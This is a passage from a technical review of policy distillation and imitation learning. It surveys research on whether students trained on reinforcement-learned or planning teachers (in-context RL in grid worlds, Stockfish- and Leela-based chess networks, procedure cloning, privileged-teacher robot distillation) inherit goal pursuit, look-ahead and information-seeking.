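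The two networks had the same design and loss, but because their data differed, only one looked for reward in tasks it hadn't seen. A supervised loss therefore doesn't by itself rule out goal pursuit. If the recordings show an agent searching for something and then exploiting what it finds, a student can learn to do both. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that ordinary policy distillation would produce such a student, since it usually records finished experts.

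### Expert actions, clumsy histories

The comparison leaves open whether the student has to see its teacher improve. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that it doesn't. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) consists of recorded steps from a task, a state from the same task, and the best action in that state. The recorded steps can come from random actions, but the action the student learns to copy always comes from an expert.

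The student searches for the goal even though no expert in this data does. An empty context doesn't identify the task, so the student's predictions spread over the actions that would be best in different tasks. Sampling from these predictions takes it to different places, and once it finds a reward, the predictions narrow. Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions and with a slightly modified training method, the student performs posterior sampling. This well-understood exploration method repeatedly draws a task consistent with the evidence and acts as if that task were the true one.

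On 20 held-out goals in a 10-by-10 Dark Room, DPT scored 61.5 when given a context of random steps that had earned 1.1 points on average. It also found the goals faster than a student trained by algorithm distillation when both started with an empty context. In another experiment, PPO agents supplied both the expert actions and the histories, and DPT did about as well as it had with perfect labels. This version is close to ordinary policy distillation from reinforcement-learning experts, except that the student is given a learner's history of good and bad actions before it copies the expert's action.

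The expert-trained student, then, lacked examples of failure in its context, and using expert actions as targets was not an obstacle. The proof is consistent with this, because it requires the actions in the context to depend only on what the agent had observed, which excludes recordings of experts who already knew the goal. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) explicitly treats the algorithm that generates the context and the one that supplies the actions to copy as separate choices.

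### Is it just one simple rule?

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* objects that Dark Room doesn't require anything worth calling reinforcement learning. A student can do well with the rule "if an earlier episode ended in reward, go where it ended, and otherwise wander", because the tasks differ only in the position of the goal and a single success reveals it. According to the post, it would be impressive if a student trained on Dark Room and then learned a task with keys and locked boxes.

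This is a fair description of Dark Room, and Laskin and colleagues' other results do little to exclude such rules. In Dark Key-to-Door, the rule has to include two places. Students trained on 18 or fewer of its tasks didn't learn to improve at all on new ones, and the best had trained on more than 1,000, which is a lot of training for a rule as simple as returning to where the reward was.

But like the wall-follower's rule, this one can still amount to goal pursuit within a family of tasks. The objection limits how widely the claim applies, and it also suggests that "learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm" overstates what the student took from its teacher.

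In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) question whether even held-out goals are an adequate test. If the training goals were on the black squares of a chessboard, a student could reach a white square by blending routes it already knew. They therefore placed goals and obstacles mostly near the center in training and mostly near the edges in testing. Their distilled student still improved from episode to episode in the grid world, though more slowly than a network trained directly on reward. It did worse with simulated robots, and failed in tasks where a robot had to run without exceeding a hidden speed limit.

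A better teacher seems to help. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replaced the learning histories with those of a purpose-built teacher that doesn't know the goal, searches until its first reward and then hands over to an expert. In a driving task with goals near the edge, the earlier student rarely reached the goal. The new one reached it in 49% of its final episodes, although the two evaluations differ in other ways. In a similar task with a simpler robot, the figure was only 17%.

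In these tasks, reaching the goal can also conflict with avoiding obstacles, which take points from a safety budget. Moeini and colleagues' distilled student didn't consistently take more risks when it had a larger budget, while their reward-trained network did. Kwon and colleagues recorded some of their teacher's histories with varying budgets. In the grid world, students trained on these histories got more reward and lost fewer points than students whose teacher always started with the largest budget. How a student balanced reaching the goal against avoiding harm depended on whether its training data showed that choice.

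### Following reward instead of holding a goal

One might also object to the conclusion by saying that the student in Dark Room has no goal and only follows a signal in its input. The student has no lasting preference for (7, 8), and if the reward is at (2, 3) in a new run, it will go there.

That is right about the square, but the source algorithm didn't favor (7, 8) either until it was rewarded there. Teacher and student share a tendency to find out what earns reward and do more of it. The bandit experiment shows this tendency more clearly than Dark Room does. In training, the better rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and in testing they were under even-numbered arms 95% of the time. RL², which had trained on reward, adapted poorly to the switch. The student did nearly as well as its teacher, UCB, a hand-designed algorithm that favors arms that have given high rewards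 or that it has seldom tried. UCB keeps no record of earlier tasks, so it couldn't have learned to prefer odd arms, and the student apparently copied this lack of preference. Training on reward encouraged exploiting the pattern, so in this experiment imitation preserved the pursuit of reward better than reward training did.

The CoinRun agent had "go right" in its weights, but the distilled student's weights hold only a way of using rewards, and it works out where to go from its context. Anyone who controls the reward entries in that context can therefore redirect it, so a false reward at (2, 3) should send it there. In Dark Room, it isn't meaningful to ask whether the student would then prefer true rewards to false ones, because the reward entries are its only information about the outcome.

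Lee and colleagues' results count against the weaker reading that DPT merely repeats whatever came before a reward. When its context contained a random walk that happened to touch the goal, DPT went straight to the goal instead of retracing the walk, which suggests that it had identified the goal's location. The evidence that Laskin and colleagues' student does more than repeat is thinner, since most of its rewarded episodes came from its own increasingly direct attempts.

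Moving the goal halfway through a run would be more revealing. The goal never moves in Dark Room histories, so the student has no examples of a learner abandoning a square that used to give reward. It might resume the search, or it might keep returning to the old square like the expert-trained student. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends that researchers who filter learning histories keep the steps that show when earlier experience has stopped being valid. A student needs those steps to learn when to stop relying on that experience.

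### Beyond one family of tasks

Training on many tasks isn't enough for broad generalization. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) contains learning histories for 28,876 grid-world tasks with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they are side by side. The usual methods, including algorithm distillation and DPT, struggled with new tasks of this kind.

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) extended algorithm distillation to 87 tasks in robotics and industrial control. They imitated learning histories by adding noise to a finished expert's actions and gradually reducing it, so no agent was learning in the recordings. The student still improved over successive episodes and came close to its teachers on the training tasks. It also coped with gravity 10% stronger or weaker than in training.

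Its results on new tasks were poor. It reached 47% of the expert's score at unlocking a door with a robot arm, but did no better than chance at picking an object out of a bin. These tasks used the same robot and controls as many of the training tasks, so they are close to the test that the forum post asked for. One explanation is that the student had learned to recognize which of its 87 tasks it was in and act like that task's expert, which doesn't help on a new task. Moeini and colleagues also tried noisy experts as teachers, but the resulting students didn't adapt to goals near the edge.

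The successor model is considerably better. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) switched to the DPT method and trained a model on 209 tasks in ten domains, then tested it on 46 others. With demonstrations in its context, the model matched the experts on unseen driving and control tasks and reached 78% and 92% of their level in two kinds of energy management. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well without demonstrations. It also reached 85% of the expert level on familiar robot-arm tasks with goals in new positions, again using only its own attempts.

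The two domains where it still needed demonstrations involve unfamiliar kinds of manipulation with a robot arm or a pair of hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they have learned but still limited in their ability to explore. The model also can't be used in a new domain without further training, because each group of tasks with its own sensors and controls needs separately trained input and output layers.

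## Copying a planner: chess without search and procedure cloning

Students trained on learning histories could learn to search because the histories contained searching. A planner, however, works through possible continuations before it picks a move, and the game record contains only the move. A student trained on such records might learn to look ahead, or learn which kinds of moves tend to be good in which kinds of positions.

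The difference matters for goal pursuit because an agent that can work out where its actions lead can find another route to its goal when the usual one is blocked. Researchers have trained students on a planner's value estimates, on the results of its searches, and on the individual steps of a search.

### Stockfish's judgments without the search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish 16. Stockfish searches many continuations and scores the resulting positions with a small neural network, which its developers trained on the scores of an earlier version. Because Stockfish is a search program and not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the experiment can show whether a student can copy a planner, but not what a student inherits from a teacher trained on reward.

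The positions came from 10 million human games on the chess server Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves from about 530 million positions. The scoring would have taken a single machine more than 24 years.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets. One student predicted the chance of winning after a given move and played the move with the highest prediction. Another predicted the chance of winning from a given position, so it tried each legal move and chose the one that left the opponent worst off. The third, an ordinary clone, predicted Stockfish's best move. The table shows results for small networks, with ratings in Elo points above the clone. A lead of 250 points means scoring about 80% of the points against the weaker player.

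| What the student predicted | Puzzles solved | Rating, trained on the same games | Rating, trained on equally many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Scoring every legal move yields about thirty times as many examples per game, which explains the difference between the two value students but not why both beat the clone. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone carries too little information, and that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

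In Atari, copying values had worked worst. A likely reason for the reversal is that a bad chess move usually does far more harm than a bad joystick press, so small errors in the estimates seldom change which move looks best. The difference in training method accounts for little of the reversal. The Atari students minimized squared error, while the chess students sorted values into bins, but a chess student trained with squared error still solved 80.8% of the puzzles.

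The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned the values of moves. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Its Lichess rating in fast games was 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the rating against humans grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the ratings come from online speed chess and run well above over-the-board ratings.

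### Won games that the student doesn't finish

The same networks sometimes failed to win when they had an overwhelming advantage. In one game against a human, a small network could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that led to mate in five. The slower route would have been harmless if the network had stuck to it, but it had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could start on a different route every turn.

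The training labels explain this behavior. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it outputs the number of moves remaining, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these outputs to a 100% chance of winning. They also sorted the percentages into 128 bins, so everything above about 99.2% had the same label. A mate in three, a mate in twenty and a move that merely kept an enormous advantage therefore had identical targets. The loss didn't favor moves that finished the game sooner, so tiny errors in the student's estimates determined which of these moves it played.

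Delay is risky because the student can still blunder. A player with a 1% chance per move of throwing away a win keeps it 95% of the time over five moves but only 55% of the time over sixty. Labels that favored faster mates could have made the student hurry. For example, reducing the value by 1% for each move remaining until mate would have given the two knight checks values of about 97% and 95%, which fall into different bins. Cloning the best move would not have solved the problem with these data, because the researchers broke ties between moves arbitrarily.

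The remedy was to consult the teacher, Stockfish, during play. If the student gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. A second rule dealt with draws by repetition, which the student couldn't detect because it saw only the current position. Stockfish's search therefore supplied the commitment that the student lacked, and playing-strength ratings earned with its help don't show how often the student would have won alone.

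The student fails the completion test. It behaves as if it were keeping its chance of winning high. Until the position is nearly won, this is almost the same as trying to checkmate the opponent. The failure can't be blamed on imitation in general, because the student was trained on labels that no longer reflected Stockfish's preference for quicker mates.

Gaps in the data can also cause the problem. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose designers left the last part of long games out of its main training targets and reduced its search there. The program then often failed to convert its advantages into wins before the move limit. By contrast, Miłosz and colleagues write that a network trained to imitate the searches of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero already converts decided positions well.

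Finding a good first move also doesn't guarantee a win. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested language models on Chinese chess and reports that Gemini chose the reference first move in 45.1% of winning positions but went on to win only 22.1% of them.

### Strange boards and a new objective

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a clone of the same size on Stockfish's best moves, leaving out every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the clone on positions of that kind.

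The clone generalized the rules of chess better than the strategy. On the unfamiliar boards with extra pieces, 97% of its moves were legal, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary boards. On boards where White had up to fifteen knights and four rooks against a lone king, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. White can presumably win those positions in many ways, so a different move doesn't necessarily lose the win. Still, the clone's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14% of the time.

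In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, which makes memorized openings useless. A small network from Ruoss and colleagues fell from a rating of 2054 to 1539 when it played this variant against other programs. Mészáros and colleagues' clone kept its rating on Lichess but dropped from third to fifth of six in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. They suggest the results differ because human opponents also rely on memorized openings, while Stockfish searches just as well from any starting position. Checkmate is still the objective in Chess960, so these results measure competence more than goals.

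Horde comes closer to a moved-goal test. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The clone won fewer than a third of its games as Black against weakened versions of an engine built for such variants, and came last in the tournament. Even its wins are weak evidence of the goal it was pursuing, because its input didn't indicate the new objective and capturing undefended pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess.

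### Leela learns from its own search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is much closer to policy distillation from a reinforcement-learned teacher. It learns by playing against itself. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly tries out continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. Leela's network guides the search with a policy, which suggests moves, and a value estimate, which predicts the outcome. Training uses the ordinary distillation loss to make the policy match the search, with each move's share of the visits as its target probability.

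The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to predict the search's moves, and the improved network then guides the next round of searches. The whole loop is reinforcement learning because the network learns its value estimates from the results of the games.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network trained by supervised learning on the searches of an earlier model. They turned off the search and asked whether the network alone had learned to look ahead.

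They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and a white rook mates on h4. A network that looks ahead should hold some information about h4 before it moves the knight. Leela's network is convenient for testing this because it is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token.

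The test, called activation patching, compares the puzzle with a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece removed. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that changed the strong network's top move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They ran the strong network on both boards, then ran it on the original board again, replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, the original activations at that square had held information the network used to find the move.

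Patching the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

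Two more experiments support this result. One component of the network, an attention head, often passes information from the landing square of the player's second move to the landing square of the first. Setting the single number that controls this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than disabling the head's other 4,095 connections together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the landing square of the second move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

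So a student can learn to look ahead from the results of a search without seeing its steps, at least in some positions. These puzzles were unusually tactical, and the researchers selected ones that the network solved. The analysis also followed only one line of play, whereas a search compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network weighs alternative lines and represents moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though only faintly at that distance. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

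### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

The same network can find a winning move in an earlier layer and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solved and the final layer did not. In 45.6% of these, the winning line ends in checkmate.

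The experiments of Jenner and colleagues, repeated on these puzzles, showed that the network was still looking ahead, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Most of the winning moves were checks or captures, and most of the lines involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its value estimate favored the position after the winning move 97% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to late layers that favor safe positions. When they shifted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed.

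They also ran the search from Leela's training procedure on these positions. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so a perfect copy of the teacher would have played it. The positions probably never came up in training. In most positions that did come up, playing safe and playing to win would have led to similar moves, much as "go right" and "go to the goal" lead to the same actions in an ordinary corridor.

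The puzzles are therefore an accidental conflict test, because winning requires giving up safety. The search played the winning moves, while the student trained on it played safer ones, even though it had learned enough look-ahead to find the win. Sandmann and colleagues picked positions where the student failed, so these puzzles overstate how often the two differ. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the student solved 88.6%, and weakening its caution fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones.

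Miłosz and colleagues give two general reasons why a network trained to copy a search may play badly without searching. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and the weaker player reaches positions unlike those in the recorded games. They fine-tuned a newer Leela network by having it play itself without search and rewarding it for game results. Its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

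Fine-tuning with the reward did not have to teach the network many new moves, because the original network already ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Fine-tuning recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. A version trained only on puzzles gained the most tactical skill but lost about 260 Elo points in play, which suggests that puzzle scores are not a reliable measure of how well a student pursues a win.

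### Imitating the search itself

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained students on the steps a planner took to reach its decision. In their first experiment, the expert was breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a maze. The algorithm is hand-written, so this teacher, again, was not trained by reinforcement learning.

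The algorithm starts at the agent's square and marks every square that it can reach in one step, then every square it can reach in two, and so on. At each square, it records the action that led there. When it reaches the goal, it follows those actions backward to the agent, which shows the first action of the shortest path. Yang and colleagues saved the whole map of marks after each step. If $s$ is the maze, $x_1, \dots, x_L$ are the successive maps and $a$ is the action, the student learns to maximize the probability

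$$p(a, x_1, \dots, x_L \mid s) = p(a \mid x_L)\prod_{l=1}^{L} p(x_l \mid x_{l-1}), \qquad x_0 = s$$

An ordinary clone learns only $p(a \mid s)$, the probability of each action given the state. In a new maze, the procedure-cloning student fills in one map after another without running the original algorithm. When the path traced back from the goal has an action marked on the student's square, the student takes that action.

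The training sets contained between 5 and 40 mazes, with one recorded path each. In the larger, 32-by-32 mazes, the students succeeded at the following rates:

| Student | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | Close to 100% | 0% |
| Procedure cloning | Not needed for the comparison | 100% |

The ordinary clone had enough capacity to learn the routes it saw, but a new layout blocks those routes, so its complete failure resembles failing a blocked-route test. Procedure cloning succeeded on new layouts, perhaps partly because each step of the search depends only on neighboring squares, and a single maze contains many examples of that local rule. The correct first step, by contrast, can depend on a wall at the far side of the maze.

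Yang and colleagues trained another clone to predict the search maps as a side task while choosing its action directly. It did better than the ordinary clone in smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so exposure to the steps wasn't enough. The successful student had to work through the steps before acting. Its network also applied the same operation repeatedly, which suits this algorithm, so some of its advantage may come from the design. The design is unlikely to explain all of it, because a network with a built-in planning procedure also generalized poorly.

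The advantage was smaller where the procedure was less complete. In a simulated task in which two robot arms sweep particles into bowls, the student first predicted the scripted expert's target point. It scored 83.9%, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In miniature Atari games, the expert was a tree search like AlphaZero's, and the student predicted the final image of the planned sequence, then the planned actions in reverse order. It outscored the clones when the games were made harder or sometimes repeated the previous action at random. The search itself did poorly with those random repeats.

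*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) applies a related idea to chess by training a policy to look ahead directly instead of relying on a hand-designed search.

### What the target carried over

| Case | What the student copied | What transferred | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish's estimates of winning chances | Strong play in new positions | Sometimes didn't finish won games |
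| Leela, as studied by Jenner and colleagues | How often a search visited each move | Some look-ahead | Caution sometimes overrode the winning move |
| Yang and colleagues, in mazes | Each step of a search | Route-finding in new layouts | Needed a record of the expert's steps |

The teachers, networks and tasks all differed, so these results don't establish that copying more of the planning transfers more of the planner. Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. A fair comparison would use one planner and one set of positions to train identical students separately on the planner's values, visit counts and search steps. Activation patching could then show which students look ahead, and closing familiar routes could show whether looking ahead helps them.

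The maze student's goal came from its input, as RoboCat's did, so moving the goal on the map should redirect it.

Most teachers trained by reinforcement learning have no search steps to record. A network that plays Atari games turns an image into an action in one forward pass, and any planning it does is hidden in its activations. A student can learn that planning only if looking ahead helps it predict the teacher's actions, which is how Leela's network learned to plan.

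## Teachers that know more than their students

A robot simulator contains exact values for quantities that a real robot can only estimate, such as ground friction or the position of a door handle. Robotics researchers often use reinforcement learning to train a teacher with these values, known as privileged information, as extra inputs, because they help the teacher learn faster. They then distill the teacher into a student that receives only what the real robot's sensors can provide.

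The chess students saw the same board as their teachers, but a robot student sees less than its teacher. Two situations can therefore look identical to the student even though the teacher acts differently in them. Weihs, Jain and colleagues call the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap (*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, 2020).

### Poisoned Doors

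In the paper's main example, an agent has to choose one of four doors. The first has a combination lock, with the same combination in every episode. Entering it correctly earns 1 point, and getting it wrong earns nothing. The other three doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, is worth 2 points, and opening either of the other two loses 2 points. The teacher is told which door is worth 2 points, but the student can't find out before it chooses.

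| Agent | What it does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Opens the good door | 2 |
| Perfect clone | Opens one of the three unlocked doors at random | (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 |
| Best possible student | Enters the combination | 1 |

The clone never tries the locked door because the teacher never does. With $N$ doors instead of four, the clone's expected reward is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as $N$ grows, while the best possible student still earns 1.

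### The average teacher

Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If $s$ is the full situation and $o$ is what the student sees of it, the clone with the lowest possible loss is

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, \text{the student sees } o\big]$$

The student has to use the same action probabilities in all situations that look the same to it. The cross-entropy is lowest when these equal the teacher's average probabilities across those situations. In Poisoned Doors, that means one third for each unlocked door. The clone's loss when choosing a door therefore can't fall below ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, even though the teacher always makes the same choice in a given situation.

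More data can't help, because the clone is already the best possible imitation. Letting the student act while the teacher labels its choices doesn't help either. This can change how much each situation counts in the average of the teacher's choices, but the average still gives no probability to an action the teacher never takes in any of them. A teacher that knows where the goal is has no reason to read a sign or settle for a safe option, and a clone that never does these things fails the information test.

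This doesn't necessarily mean the clone lost a goal its teacher had. The teacher never had to choose a door without knowing which was good, so it might do no better than the clone if researchers withheld that information. Reward depends on how well the student does with the information it has. Reward training therefore discourages random guessing, which lowers the student's score, while the imitation loss is lowest when the student guesses in the right proportions.

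The averaged policy is sometimes useful. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also learned from experts that knew the goal, and spreading its choices helped it explore Dark Room. A wrong guess there does little harm and rules out a square, whereas a wrong guess in Poisoned Doors ends the episode.

Another example from Weihs and colleagues is in between. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The goal is at one end, and the agent can see only nearby squares. If each end is ten squares away and the agent sees one square in each direction, the best plan is to walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A clone trained evenly on all situations steps left or right at random until it sees an end. It always reaches the goal eventually, but it takes 91 steps on average.

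### Using reward where the teacher can't be copied

Weihs and colleagues developed a training method, ADVISOR, that uses imitation only where the student could in principle reproduce the teacher's action. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, with the same observations as the student. Where this policy matches the teacher closely, the student trains mostly on imitation. Elsewhere, it trains mostly on reward. The weight on imitation is

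$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(s))}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the two policies diverge. At the choice of door, the KL divergence is ln 3. With $\alpha = 4$, imitation gets a weight of only 1/81, so the student learns almost entirely from reward. Kickstarting, by contrast, usually reduces the teacher's influence everywhere as training goes on.

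The researchers also tested the method in grids where the agent had to get past rivers of lava. In one version the grid was dark until the agent used a light switch. The teacher was a hand-written shortest-path program, not an agent trained by reinforcement learning. It could find its way in the dark, so it never used the switch. The table shows average rewards for the best method of each type, with ten random choices of training settings. The highest reward a student could expect is 1 in each task.

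| Training | Poisoned Doors | Lava, lights on | Lava, lights off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Standard combinations of the two | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

In Poisoned Doors, the student could learn from reward alone to avoid the unlocked doors, but not to find the right combination out of 59,049. ADVISOR probably succeeded because the student learned from reward to choose the locked door and from the teacher to enter the combination. In the dark lava grid, the student likewise had to learn from reward to use the switch, and then learn the route from the teacher.

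The advantage was smaller in realistic 3D buildings. When the task was to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. When the task was to find an object of a given type, reward alone did slightly better than ADVISOR (31.6% against 29.9%), and imitation alone succeeded in 13.6% of episodes.

### Walking reveals the ground

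Distillation from privileged teachers has nevertheless worked very well for walking robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020), the teacher for a four-legged robot received the height of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. The student had no camera and received a walking direction and up to two seconds of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. It learned by walking in simulation while the teacher supplied the right actions.

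The simulation contained only rigid ground, but the student controlled real robots as they walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. In a comparison using shorter memories, a student trained by distillation learned to walk, while the same network trained directly on reward never learned to balance.

The student couldn't see the ground, but it could copy the teacher's reactions to it because the ground affected the student's legs. If a front foot hit a step, the robot lifted that foot higher on the next swing. A decoder trained on the student's activations could then detect that the ground ahead was higher. Students with only 20 milliseconds of memory had much more trouble with high steps, especially when the hind legs reached them.

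So a student can overcome the imitation gap if it can infer the missing facts from its history. The robot in this case got the evidence it needed by walking, without doing anything its teacher wouldn't. The method can fail when the evidence comes too late. Lee and colleagues point out that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone tells it to. The direction it walks in is an input, like RoboCat's goal pictures, so the student didn't inherit it from the teacher.

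*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this depends on the environment. In its model, each observation has a small probability $\delta$ of being misleading. If the environment changes predictably, evidence accumulates, and an ideal student loses an amount of reward at most proportional to $\delta$, however long the episode lasts. If it changes randomly, old observations lose their value. In the worst case, the difference between the student's behavior and the teacher's grows in proportion to $\delta$ times the length of the episode, up to a limit, even if the student remembers everything.

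Song and colleagues experimented with simulated walking bodies, using students that saw the last few camera images. Without added noise, on-policy distillation gave the best results on all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning from images. With enough random noise in the motors, reinforcement learning did better. The best teacher for a noisy environment was often one that had trained with even more noise, perhaps because it acted more similarly in states that the student couldn't tell apart.

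They also found that the shortfall of ordinary clones grew strongly with episode length. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth, but their students could represent their teachers' policies, which students that lack the teacher's information often can't do.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Memory can also mislead a student. In recordings of a teacher that knows which end of the corridor holds the goal, every step to the right means the goal is on the right. If a clone trained on these recordings happens to step right first, its history looks like that of a teacher whose goal is on the right, so it keeps going right. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls it a "delusion" when a student treats its own actions as evidence about the task in this way.

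In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study students that can eventually work out the hidden facts during an episode. They prove that on-policy training suits this problem better because the student learns to recover from its early mistakes. Students trained only on recordings often repeat their past actions. But on-policy training can't teach a student to look for information if the teacher never recommends it.

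### Recent tests of information-seeking

In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) tested this in two small grid worlds. In Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has to reach one of the four corners, but only the teacher knows which. Checking all four takes at most 28 of the 60 steps allowed. In TunnelVision, the agent has to get past obstacles. The teacher sees every neighboring square, while the student sees only the three squares in front of it and has to turn to look around.

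| Student's training | Success in Corners | Success in TunnelVision |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, teacher acts | 24% | 12% |
| Copying, student acts | 38% | 15% |
| Reward plus a constant pull toward the teacher | 28% | 0% |
| Reward only | 100% | 100% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% |

The copies' teachers succeeded every time. The 24% in Corners is about what a student would get by picking one corner at random and never trying another. When Mammadov and colleagues gave students the same information as their teachers, all the earlier methods matched or nearly matched the teachers, so the missing information seems to explain the failures. The third row shows that a teacher with too much information can even keep a student from learning what it would have learned from reward alone.

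RAIL avoids the problem by restricting the teacher. It converts the observations of teacher and student into a shared representation, trained to keep only what both can recover. The teacher then learns from reward using that representation. In Corners, a separate network predicted the correct corner from the teacher's representation 25.4% of the time, about chance, so the teacher had to learn to search. The student then ran the same policy on its own observations, so this is not distillation in the usual sense. The result still fits the finding from algorithm distillation that a student can learn to search from a teacher that searches.

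The same problem occurs in models that work with images and text. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher was a copy of the student that received an enlarged view of the relevant part of an image. The student could get such a view itself by using a tool. Distillation trained the student to give the teacher's answers but not to obtain the view, and afterward it used the tool less often. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the averaging result for language models whose teacher sees a reference solution.

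*PAST* (2026) constructs an example in which a perfect teacher even teaches its student nothing. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The student starts out choosing each digit by a coin flip. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's complete attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so it would always succeed by itself. But the student has only the digits written so far, which don't predict the last one. The teacher's average recommendation is therefore also a coin flip, and training changes nothing. With ten digits, the student still succeeds only once in 512 attempts on average, although it could succeed every time by repeating its first digit.

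Recent work on humanoid robots includes both successful distillation and the use of reward to teach what distillation leaves out. In *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), students using camera or depth images learned from a privileged teacher to carry several objects in turn. They received written instructions for which object to move next and where, and they kept the teacher's ability to complete these long tasks. In *ULTRA* (2026), the student continued distillation in some simulations while training on a goal-reaching reward in others.

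In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) also trained their student further with reward after distillation. The teacher knew exactly where the door and its handle were, while the student relied mainly on a camera. During this training, the student learned to keep the objects it was handling in view, which the teacher had never demonstrated. The finished robot opened real doors in 83% of attempts, compared with 80% for expert human operators controlling the same robot.

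## Language models trained on the outputs of reinforcement-learned models

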